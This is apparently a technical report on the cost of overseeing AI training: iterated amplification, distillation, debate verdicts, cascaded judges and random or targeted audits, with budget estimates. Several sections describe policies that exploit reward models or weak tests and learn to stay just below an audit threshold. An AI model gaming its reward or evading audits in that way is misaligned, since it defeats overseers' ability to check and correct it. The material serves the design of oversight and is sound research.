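OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. A person may be unable to judge a complete defence plan but can split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact. By splitting further, they eventually reach questions a person can answer alone, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

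The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues runs four processes at the same time:

1. A person answers questions by putting a fixed number of subquestions to copies of the current policy and combining the results. The system records each exchange.
2. A second model, the imitator, learns from these records to predict each subquestion and final answer.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and, with copies of the policy, answers many more questions. The system saves each question with its final answer.
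4. The policy trains on the saved pairs.

At first the policy answers at random, and the person can answer only the easiest questions. Once the policy has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the policy then learns these too. The imitator also has to keep learning, because the subanswers it works with change as the policy improves.

A subquestion can depend on the answers to earlier ones, so the system has to ask them one after another. This doesn't have to delay training, because the policy can train on saved answers. To keep training stable, the subanswers come from a copy of the policy whose weights are a running average over about 1,000 batches. For a policy with 70 billion parameters, storing this copy would add at least 140 GB to the 2,240 GB that the policy and imitator need.

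### What the toy experiments needed

The 2018 experiments used a simple program in place of the person. The table shows how the program split the questions in each of the five tasks and how many times the system called the program.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after up to 63 identical shuffles | Ask about half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
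| Find the value of a variable in a chain of definitions | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all strings that match a pattern | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Find the label that belongs to a group of connected points | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
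| Find the shortest distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn these tasks. At a minute each, a person would need 400 hours for 24,000 calls and more than 80 working years for ten million answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more calls, because imitating a person is harder than imitating a short program. Their experiments don't show whether people can split realistic questions well.

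Amplification needed at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning, and about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both the policy and the imitator. The policy then trained on that answer about ten times, so generating it took about as long as learning from it. If a developer used each answer only once, generation would take about ten times as long as training, and the total computation would be about 11 times that of supervised learning instead of twice.

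The experiments also saved computation by asking many questions about the same material. Each network of points, for example, came with 64 or 128 questions by the end of training. The policy processed the network once and reused the result for every question and subquestion, which made training about ten times as fast. A language model could similarly reuse the KV cache of a long document.

### What distillation saves

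If every question has $q$ subquestions and the tree has $d$ levels below the main question, the full tree contains

$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^d = \frac{q^{d+1}-1}{q-1}$$

questions. With five subquestions and four levels, that is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781. An amplification step asks the policy only the five subquestions at the top, because the policy has already learned to answer each of them without splitting it further.

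| Levels | Questions in the full tree | Subquestions in one amplification step | Chance of a correct main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 95% |
| 2 | 31 | 5 | 78% |
| 3 | 156 | 5 | 28% |
| 4 | 781 | 5 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that each answer at the bottom of the tree is correct 99% of the time and that a single wrong one makes the main answer wrong.

The saving during training is smaller than 781 to 5 because the policy has to learn the lower levels first. Suppose it needs the same number of training questions, $n$, at every level. Each of the $4n$ questions above the bottom level takes five subanswers and a combined answer, and each of the $n$ at the bottom takes one answer, for a total of $25n$ answers. Working through a full tree for each of $n$ main questions would take $781n$ answers, about 31 times as many. This comparison favors amplification, since a developer could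 also train on the lower-level answers in each full tree.

The saving is much larger after training, because each time somebody uses the finished policy, it gives one answer where the full tree would need 781. The policy may also have learned a better method than splitting the question the way the person did, since some problems are easier to solve as a whole than in independent pieces.

### Repeated rounds and inherited errors

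Iterated amplification requires the developer to train the policy on every kind of subquestion, including ones that nobody would otherwise want answered. Training also has to move roughly from easier questions to harder ones, because answers to hard questions are useless as training data until the policy can answer the easier ones.

Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a question only has to help a little. If ten copies of the policy working together do 10% better than one, the policy can still learn from their answers. But smaller improvements mean more rounds of training. If each round removed 10% of the policy's remaining errors, halving the errors would take seven rounds.

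Errors also pass from one level to the next. In the shuffling task, the policy was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate than the policy was on questions one level easier, because it needed several correct subanswers.

The last column of the table shows that to answer the main question correctly 90% of the time with four levels, the policy could get only about one in 5,900 of the bottom answers wrong. Working through the full tree would have the same problem, but distillation adds the mistakes the policy makes when imitating the answers at each level. Mistakes are also expensive to repair, because if a developer discovers that the policy has learned something false at the bottom level, they may also need to replace the answers at every level above.

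Checks can catch some errors. In the shortest-path task, the program gets two suggestions for the first step and tests whether each is connected to the starting point. If both are, it asks which is closer to the destination. These checks require extra questions, which may partly explain why the task took the most calls. Errors may also do less damage with real questions than the table suggests, since a person can often notice that one of five answers doesn't fit with the others.

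### AlphaZero: more hardware for playing than for learning

Amplification closely resembles *expert iteration*, in which a network learns to imitate a slow search that it guides. DeepMind's AlphaZero used this method to learn chess, Go and shogi. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. The network then learned to predict the move the search chose and the result of the game, which improved later searches. In amplification, the person and the copies of the policy replace the search.

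Most of AlphaZero's hardware was used to play games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), report using 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's AI chips) to generate games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The chess run therefore used about 45,000 chip-hours for generating games and 144 for training the network.

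This is a ratio of 312 to 1, although the two kinds of chip differ in speed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives 64 training chips, which would make the ratio 78 to 1.

The amount of search explains most of the imbalance. According to the earlier version, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, and each simulation needs about one evaluation by the network. Training on a position takes roughly as much computation as three evaluations. The chess run trained on about 2.9 billion positions from 44 million games, or 65 per game, so it probably used a typical position about once. Choosing a move therefore took about 270 times as much computation as learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, ran twice as many simulations per move (1,600), according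 to *Learning to Play* (2026).

In the amplification experiments, generating answers and training on them took about equal time, because each answer needed at most ten calls to each model and the policy trained on it about ten times. If a hard question needed hundreds of calls to a language model and the policy trained on the answer only once, the division of compute would be much closer to AlphaZero's, where generating games took far more compute than training.

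AlphaZero's training has a reliable standard of success because the rules of chess determine who won. Amplification's only standard is the way the person splits questions and combines answers, so nothing outside the process would reveal that the answers were getting worse. Amplification has the advantage after training, because an amplified policy can answer on its own, while AlphaZero still searches before every move, which it did on four TPUs in its matches.

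### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The models could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left.

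| Level | What the model reads | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 |
| First groups | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 |
| Second groups | Up to 8 summaries | About 3 |
| Whole book | The remaining summaries | 1 |

To follow the story, the model also read as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so it had to summarise a book's passages in order.

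If every call used all 2,048 tokens, a tree of 224 summaries would take about 460,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of the book. The larger model would need roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations to process them, slightly more than it takes to generate all 512 rollouts in the earlier example of a training step with a judge.

The method mainly saved human labor. Reading a whole book took a person over 12 hours, and writing a summary took another hour or more. A typical task in the tree took less than a fiftieth of that time. Reading and summarizing a single passage took about 6.5 minutes. Comparing two of the model's summaries took 1.8 minutes on average, because people usually made three comparisons after each reading.

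The project collected about 100,000 summaries and comparisons. Wu and colleagues estimate that the same work would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books, which implies up to about 26,000 hours of human work. They first trained the model to imitate the human summaries, then used the comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Once they had about 10,000 human summaries, an extra hour spent on comparisons improved the model much more than an extra hour spent writing summaries.

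They also simplified the training in several ways, mostly to save human work or computation:

- A fixed program split the books, so nobody had to decide how to split them and the system needed no imitator.
- The model wrote the lower-level summaries that people worked from, because having people write them would have been too expensive.
- Early training used only the first group of each book, with its 10 to 13 passages. This is about 6% of the tree, and it let the researchers avoid running the rest.
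- During reinforcement learning on the full tree, the summaries that served as inputs came from trees generated in advance, some of them by older models.
- The researchers did little tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model's training settings because of the computing cost.

People gave over 5% of the best model's book summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and over 15% a score of 5, but on average the summaries were much worse than human ones. They also scored lower than the model's work on any single level, because a book summary contains the errors from every level below it. Given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, the model summarised it as a marriage proposal.

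Training on the first group alone worked about as well as training on the full tree. Skipping most of the tree could lower the cost of training, but the experiment also found no benefit from training at the higher levels. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was even worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug, and they suggest several other possible reasons, including a lack of tuning and poor input summaries, which also made people's judgements less consistent.

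"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" also did not distill the whole summarization tree into a single model. That model would have needed to read far more than 2,048 tokens at once. Distillation would not have saved much computation either, because most of the computation went into summarizing individual passages, and any model has to read the whole book.

The first obstacle has since disappeared. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model that can read a million tokens at once, enough for most novels. But reading the book directly would still take about a quarter of the tokens the tree uses, whereas distillation cut the earlier example from 781 answers to one. Distillation therefore saves most on questions that need a lot of reasoning about a small amount of material.

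### Distillation in current training

AI companies now use distillation on a large scale, but mostly to combine skills. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, using supervised training followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. It then distilled more than ten of them into a single model, instead of using a stage of reinforcement learning on all fields together.

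The student writes its own rollouts, and training makes its probabilities for each next token more like a teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher } i}\right)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of teacher $i$, and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. A teacher only has to process the rollouts, not generate them.

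Storing the teachers' probabilities would be a bigger problem. DeepSeek's models choose each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, so at two bytes per probability, a million-token rollout would need 200 GB for each teacher. DeepSeek instead saves the teacher's final internal state for each token and calculates the probabilities from it as needed during training.

The teachers' weights stay in central storage until the system needs them, so a developer can use many teachers without keeping them all in GPU memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports more than 40 teachers in the last stage of training, some with different architectures from the student's. Keeping 40 teachers of 70 billion parameters each in GPU memory would take 5,600 GB, or 70 GPUs of 80 GB. Training the teachers is probably the larger expense.

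As in amplification, this distillation trains one model to do what previously took a larger system. But no person splits the questions, and the teachers are not copies of the student working together. The teachers get their skills from earlier training with ordinary rewards, so if one has learned to exploit its reward, the student can learn the same exploit. For tasks that a program cannot check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes having the policy score rollouts against rubrics and training it to judge as well as to answer. Any oversight takes place while the teachers are being trained, before distillation begins.

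Other projects distil models simply because it is cheaper. Reinforcement learning on models with 32 billion parameters was too expensive for *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), which instead distilled them into models with 1.5 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples, and did the reinforcement learning on those. The method that *SAGE-32B* (2026) calls "Distillation and Amplification" resembles iterated amplification mostly in name, since it mainly trains a model on five million examples of a stronger model using tools.

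*D-CORE* (2026) is closer to iterated amplification. Its model splits tasks into subtasks, solves them and then trains on its own solutions, without a stronger teacher. But the model sees a reference solution while it decides how to split a task, so somebody must already have a good answer. The model also learns to write out the subtasks instead of skipping them, so distillation doesn't shorten its answers. *D-CORE* aims to improve tool use, and it follows this training with reinforcement learning.

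DeepSeek's work on teams of agents tests the assumption behind amplification, that several copies of a model working together can do better than one. A lead agent gives parts of a programming job to other agents and reviews the combined result. With eight hours per task on one benchmark, 30.0% of the team's attempts passed nearly all the tests, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. On a harder benchmark, with 20 hours per task, the team's average score was 32.9% and the single agent's was 28.2%. These results are preliminary, and both sides had equal time but not necessarily equal computation, so the team may have used much more computation.

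To turn this into amplification, a developer would also have to train a single agent to match the team's results, and have a person, or a model imitating one, guide how the agents divide the work and combine their results. DeepSeek instead trained its lead agent to coordinate using a reward that depends mainly on how well the team does the task, so its method still needs a separate way to judge the team's work.

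## Training a cheap judge on expensive verdicts, and checking only some samples

Developers can also use distillation to speed up oversight itself, rather than to train the policy on a slow system's answers. They can run a debate or another slow procedure on some of the rollouts, train a fast scorer on the verdicts, and use only that scorer in the training loop. Alternatively, they can keep the slow procedure in the loop but have a fast scorer rate every rollout and pass on only those whose scores are uncertain or where a mistake would do the most harm.

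### What the two approaches cost

Let $c$ be the cost of a cheap score and $e$ the cost of an expensive verdict. A run has $R$ rollouts, and the developer retrains the cheap scorer $K$ times, at a cost of $F$ each time. If each retraining uses $n$ new verdicts, a distilled scorer costs

$$C_{\text{distilled}} = c + \frac{Kn}{R}\,e + \frac{KF}{R}$$

per rollout. If the system instead escalates a fraction $f$ of the rollouts, the cost is

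$$C_{\text{escalated}} = c + f\,e + \frac{KF}{R}.$$

The formulas have the same form because $Kn/R$ is also the fraction of rollouts that get an expensive verdict. But a verdict in distillation changes the scorer, which can affect the reward of every later rollout, while a verdict in escalation replaces the score of one rollout and affects others only if the developer also retrains on it.

The earlier example of a judged training step gives some numbers. For a policy with 32 billion parameters, eight votes from a 70-billion-parameter judge took 6.6 times as much computation as writing the solution. Adding a critique that costs as much as the solution brings a debate verdict to 7.6. A reward model with eight billion parameters only reads the solution, which costs 0.25, and training it on one rollout costs about three times that, or 0.75. With 5% of rollouts escalated and used once for retraining,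 oversight costs

$$0.25 + 0.05 \times 7.6 + 0.05 \times 0.75 \approx 0.67.$$

| Rollouts with a debate verdict | Cost of oversight | Oversight and generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 20% | 1.92 | 2.92 |
| 75% | 6.51 | 7.51 |
| All, with no cheap scorer | 7.60 | 8.60 |

If the developer ran debates on 5% of samples, a run the size of Qwen-CUA's would need about 100,000 debates instead of two million. Retraining the scorer adds only 0.04 in this example. Retraining it from scratch ten times, each time on all the labels collected so far, would add 0.21.

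### Debate as a source of labels

A scorer trained on debate verdicts will pick up many of their mistakes, so the verdicts should at least be better than those the judge could reach alone. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, chose whether to agree with it. The solver and critic then argued their positions in two rounds, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the solver defended its solution without a critic.

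The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
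| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped only where the critic had a real advantage over the judge. At classifying solutions, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than a judge that saw only the solution, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In these two pairs, the judge also did much less checking after seeing the critic's output. The models were better at checking than at solving in all five pairs, so that alone is not enough for debate to help.

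Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. When verdicts are used as rewards, accepting a wrong solution is more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because training then reinforces the wrong solution.

A critique can also substitute for a bigger judge. On the programming problems, the 35-billion-parameter judge scored 66.1 when it saw only the solution, and one with 122 billion parameters scored 80.1. With a single critique, the smaller judge scored 84.6 and the larger one 84.7. But the smaller judge's initial low score was partly due to its instructions. With a simpler prompt, it scored 74.6 without a critique, and a full debate added 7.3 points, half as much as before.

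Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, went further and trained a model on labels derived from debates. They used questions with two possible labels, such as whether a proposed answer is correct:

1. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argued for opposite labels over three turns.
2. Four models with seven billion parameters learned to predict the true label from the question and a debate. Each of the four read a different debate about the same question.
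3. These four models labelled a second set of questions, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the average of their predictions.

On science questions, the final model was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% when the labels came from a small model that had seen no debates, and 93.4% with true labels. On the other three datasets, the gain was 0.6 or 0.7 points. One of those gains means little, because every model scored around 50% on that dataset, roughly what guessing would give.

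Most of the improvement required several debates per question. A single debate gave 91.7% on the science questions, and four small models that all read the same debate gave 91.8%. Four three-turn debates come to 12 turns per question, or up to 240,000 for a dataset of 20,000 questions. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is expensive. Their final model works much like a distilled scorer, since it classifies an answer without a debate, whereas the four small models need new debates for every question.

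### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Escalation requires a way to tell which of the cheap judge's scores are unreliable. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model that compares two responses and estimates how unfamiliar the pair is, given the model's training data. They sent the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Unfamiliarity is a better signal than close scores, because two responses may get close scores when they are equally good, and a stronger judge cannot help with that.

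They trained an eight-billion-parameter policy this way, using four responses to each prompt. The table compares its win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, when the judge received the most unfamiliar pairs and when it received a similar number of random pairs.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Unfamiliar pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
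| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

The differences are small, and the judge did not compare every pair in any run, so it is unclear how much of the possible benefit escalation provided. The random calls may have done harm at the lower rates because the system treated each of the judge's verdicts as nearly certain, which gave a few pairs outsized influence on the reward.

Difficult cases also take longer to judge. On one benchmark, sending the judge the most unfamiliar 24% of pairs added 433 seconds, while sending it the same number of random pairs added 254 seconds. The $e$ in the formula should therefore be the cost of a typical escalated case, which may be well above the average across all cases.

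Cascades save the most money when the cheap judge is nearly free. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probability. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts, and GPT-6 cost $12.18. When the cascade sent GPT-6 the 31% of comparisons where JEV was least confident, it was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. On two harder sets of problems, it had to send 74% to match GPT-6's accuracy, and it cost only a quarter less. Escalating just 5% is therefore a choice based on budget, and on hard tasks it may leave many of the cheap judge's mistakes uncorrected.

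Some uncertainty signals are much better than others at picking which samples to check. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared ways to choose up to a quarter of the prompts to send to a better scorer. Choosing those with the closest scores achieved only 5% of the gain from an ideal choice. Asking the judge for a confidence interval around each score raised this to 26%, and sampling five scores and measuring their spread worked about as well.

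A confident judge can also be wrong. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. A stronger judge may not correct such errors even if it checks them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades could match the best language-model judge for less than half the cost on seven sets of grading tasks, but that cheap and expensive judges tended to make the same mistakes.

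### Exploits between refreshes

Xu and colleagues tested their uncertainty signal in a training run, but the other studies of confidence used outputs that had not been optimised against the judge. During training, the policy can learn to exploit a distilled scorer before the scorer is next refreshed. In a cascade, the policy gains most from outputs that the scorer is confidently wrong about, because those never reach the stronger judge. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) sets the threshold at each level of a cascade so that accepted verdicts agree with human ones at a chosen rate, but a threshold set on one policy's outputs may not achieve that rate on the outputs of a later policy.

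The usual responses are to collect fresh labels, escalate rollouts when the scorer is uncertain, and audit some rollouts at random. The first two leave the gaps just described, but a random audit doesn't depend on the scorer flagging anything. With 2,048 rollouts per step and 5% audited, about 102 get an expensive verdict. An exploit that occurs in 1% of rollouts then has a 95% chance of appearing in an audit within three steps. If it occurs in 0.1% of rollouts, reaching the same chance takes 30 steps. The developer still has to recognise the exploit, and the expensive verdict has to be right.

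Finding an exploit is easier than training it away. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, using a reward model that favoured copying the suggestion. Accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%. Replacing the reward model's score with the true score on 5% of rollouts made no difference, and replacing it on 20% raised the final accuracy to only 45%.

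A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an exploit scores 1 with the cheap scorer and 0 when audited. With 5% audits, it still earns 0.95 on average. The standard statistical remedy scales up each correction to represent the rollouts that nobody checked. If $r$ is the cheap score, $v$ the audited one and $p$ the audit rate, an audited rollout receives

$$r' = r + \frac{v - r}{p}.$$

An audited exploit then gets −19, which brings its average reward to exactly 0.

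In the arithmetic experiment, correcting and recalibrating the reward model's scores gave 98.1% accuracy with 1,288 checks, compared with 98.2% for checking all 25,600 rollouts. But the reward model had already needed 4,096 true labels, bringing the total to 5,384. A policy trained only on checked rollouts, with no reward model, used about as many labels in total and learned only slightly more slowly.

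Large corrections also work poorly with GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within the group. If one rollout in a group of 16 is heavily penalized, its advantage can go no lower than −3.75, however large the penalty. Each of the others gets about +0.25, including any exploits that the audit missed. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a better way to use a limited number of audits. In its experiments, policies wrote programs that could cheat a weak test, and a stronger test could expose the cheating.

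They audited whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest rollouts passed the weak test. An exploit gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass among 16 rollouts, but 0.97 if it is one of eight passes, so auditing a group with few passes prevents more harm. They also punished exploits more than ordinary failures. In one environment, the reward was 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for a failure and −2.5 for a caught exploit. If a caught exploit had also received 0.5, the audit would only have removed the incentive to cheat, because all rollouts in a group where every pass was an exploit would have had equal rewards, and the policy would have learned nothing from them.

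About a quarter of the rollouts were exploits when this training began. With a budget to audit a third of the passing rollouts, exploits almost disappeared within ten steps in all three runs. Auditing random groups with the same budget rule and penalty left exploits in 36% to 52% of rollouts. In a second environment, Li and colleagues came within about two points of the accuracy of a full audit with 28% as many checks. These audit rates are much higher than 5%, and Li and colleagues assumed that the stronger test was reliable, which a debate verdict may not be.

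In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for targeted audits. They trained policies of one to two billion parameters on general requests and penalized audited responses whose cheap score was too far above the score from two stronger reward models. Random audits helped as much per audit as audits of responses on which two cheap reward models disagreed. The two results are compatible because the targeting rules differ. Li and colleagues chose groups by how strongly an exploit in them would affect the policy, while Wang and colleagues chose responses that looked suspicious. A policy can learn to avoid looking suspicious, and Wang and colleagues found a small excess of responses just below the threshold that triggered an audit.

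The same study also compared rare audits with heavy fines to frequent audits with light fines, keeping the expected fine the same. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the policy's win rate by about four points, while rare audits with heavy fines were barely better than no audits. A developer therefore can't make up for a very low audit rate just by raising the penalty.

### When a check is worth its cost

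If a cheap score has probability $q$ of being wrong in a way that an expensive verdict would correct, and the mistake would cost $L$, the verdict is worth buying when

$$qL > e.$$

If a debate takes as much compute as 7.6 solutions, the figure given earlier, and the chance of a correctable mistake is 2%, the debate is worth running only when the mistake would do at least as much harm as wasting the compute for 380 solutions. Few single rollouts matter that much in ordinary training, but one containing an exploit that spreads through the rest of the run could. The rule also justifies escalating a sample that the judge scored confidently when the stakes are high, for example when an agent has deleted files or moved money.

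Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model a related choice for agents that are already in use. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Asking and overseeing each reduce the reward. When the agent and human share a reward that also penalizes unsafe actions, Overman and Bayati prove that some safe pair of strategies uses the least oversight of any safe pair, and that neither side can do better by switching to another safe strategy. In tests with two 30-billion-parameter models playing the agent and the human, training reduced safety violations in tasks that used software tools.

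The model covers careless but cooperative agents, and its safety depends on the agent asking for help. A policy that has learned to exploit its scorer has no incentive to ask, so the developer has to choose which rollouts to check during training.

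## Oversight's share of a large training budget

Checking only a sample of rollouts makes oversight cheaper, but how much oversight adds to a developer's total budget depends on the share spent on reinforcement learning. A scheme that doubles the cost of reinforcement learning adds 5% to the total if that stage is 5% of the budget, and 50% if it is half. Reinforcement learning's share was below 2% in 2022 and has grown a great deal since.

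### What reinforcement learning has cost

OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training GPT-3 further on human feedback. OpenAI reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Quadrupling the compute for reinforcement learning would have added about 5% to the total.

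Reasoning models raised oversight's share of the training budget, slowly at first. DeepSeek reported that R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU-hours to train, on top of the 2.79 million used for its base model. About two-thirds of the 147,000 went to R1-Zero, a preliminary model. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the base model cost $5.6 million and the work on R1 cost $294,000, or 5% of the total.

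Other developers reported runs of similar size in 2025. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning for three weeks. The Allen Institute for AI extended the reinforcement learning of its open model Olmo 3 by 21 days to make Olmo 3.1. ScaleRL, a study led by researchers at Meta, included a run of 100,000 GPU-hours to test whether smaller runs could predict its results.

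| Reinforcement learning | Hardware | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and data | 512 H800 GPUs | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800 GPUs | 258,000 | $535,000 |
| Olmo 3.1, extension only | 224 H100 GPUs | 113,000 | $226,000 at $2 per hour |
| ScaleRL, largest run | GB200 GPUs | 100,000 | – |

These are small sums for an AI company. But DeepSeek said in December 2025 that post-training its V3.2 model had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining it. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

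Developers spend more on reinforcement learning because it keeps improving their models. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. DeepSeek found that its agents kept improving as it added reinforcement learning steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how the company continued past the end of a single run by merging the weights of several trained models and starting another run from the merged model.

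### From operations to dollars

Where a developer gives no GPU-hours, a count of operations yields a rough cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use

$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{\text{peak speed} \times U \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour},$$

where $F$ is the number of operations and $U$ is the fraction of the GPU's peak speed that the run achieves. For an H800 GPU, the peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour and a $U$ of 15 to 35% for pretraining.

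DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens and uses about 16 billion parameters per token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining took roughly 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the GPUs ran at 25% of peak speed and cost $2 per hour, this would take 4.9 million GPU-hours and cost just under $10 million.

The best public figure for the most capable models comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital reports that these include some that set new performance records, and Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that the very largest models may have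 used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

At the same speed and price, 10²⁶ operations take 112 million GPU-hours and cost $225 million. Across Denain and Wu's full ranges, the cost is $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic's actual cost may differ, since its chips and prices may not match the ones assumed here.

Counts of operations also understate reinforcement learning's share of the cost. Generating text leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle, so Denain and Wu assume a much lower $U$ for this stage, 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If pretraining runs at 25% of peak speed and reinforcement learning at 10%, and each performs half the operations, reinforcement learning takes 71% of the GPU-hours. If it performs 5% of the operations, it takes 12%.

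### Final runs and experiments

None of these figures is the full cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs, the ones that produced released models, with everything each company spent on research compute over about a year:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
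| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where one family of video models accounts for much of the estimate. The ScaleRL study followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, and its largest run used at most a quarter of the study's total of more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

The extra compute an oversight scheme needs can seem small or large, depending on which total a developer compares it with. Suppose a developer spends 10% of its research compute on final runs and half of each final run on reinforcement learning. A scheme that quadruples the compute needed for reinforcement learning increases the compute for a final run by 150%, but adds only 15% to research compute if the developer uses the scheme only in final runs.

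That last condition is unrealistic. The DeepMind team learned that debate needed a word limit by running debates, and a developer would have to repeat such tests whenever its models or tasks changed. If half of all experimental compute also went to reinforcement learning, and every experiment used the scheme, research compute would rise by the full 150%. A developer that tests the scheme in small runs would see an increase much nearer the lower figure, but settings that work in a small run might fail in a large one.

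Even 15% is a lot compared with current safety spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that Anthropic estimated safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. An extra 15% would be two and a half times as much. The comparison is loose, because a company might well count oversight of its main training runs as ordinary model development.

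### One multiplier, three budgets

If reinforcement learning takes a share $s$ of a run's cost and oversight multiplies the cost of that stage by $m$, the whole run costs

$$1 + s(m - 1)$$

times as much as before. The table applies multipliers of 1.5, 2 and 4 to runs of three sizes. The small run is close to Olmo 3, whose training the Allen Institute put at about $2.75 million. The medium run is the size of the estimate for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the frontier run costs as much as 10²⁶ operations in the calculation above. A multiplier of 4 is about the cost ratio of a four-turn debate step in the $250 experiment.

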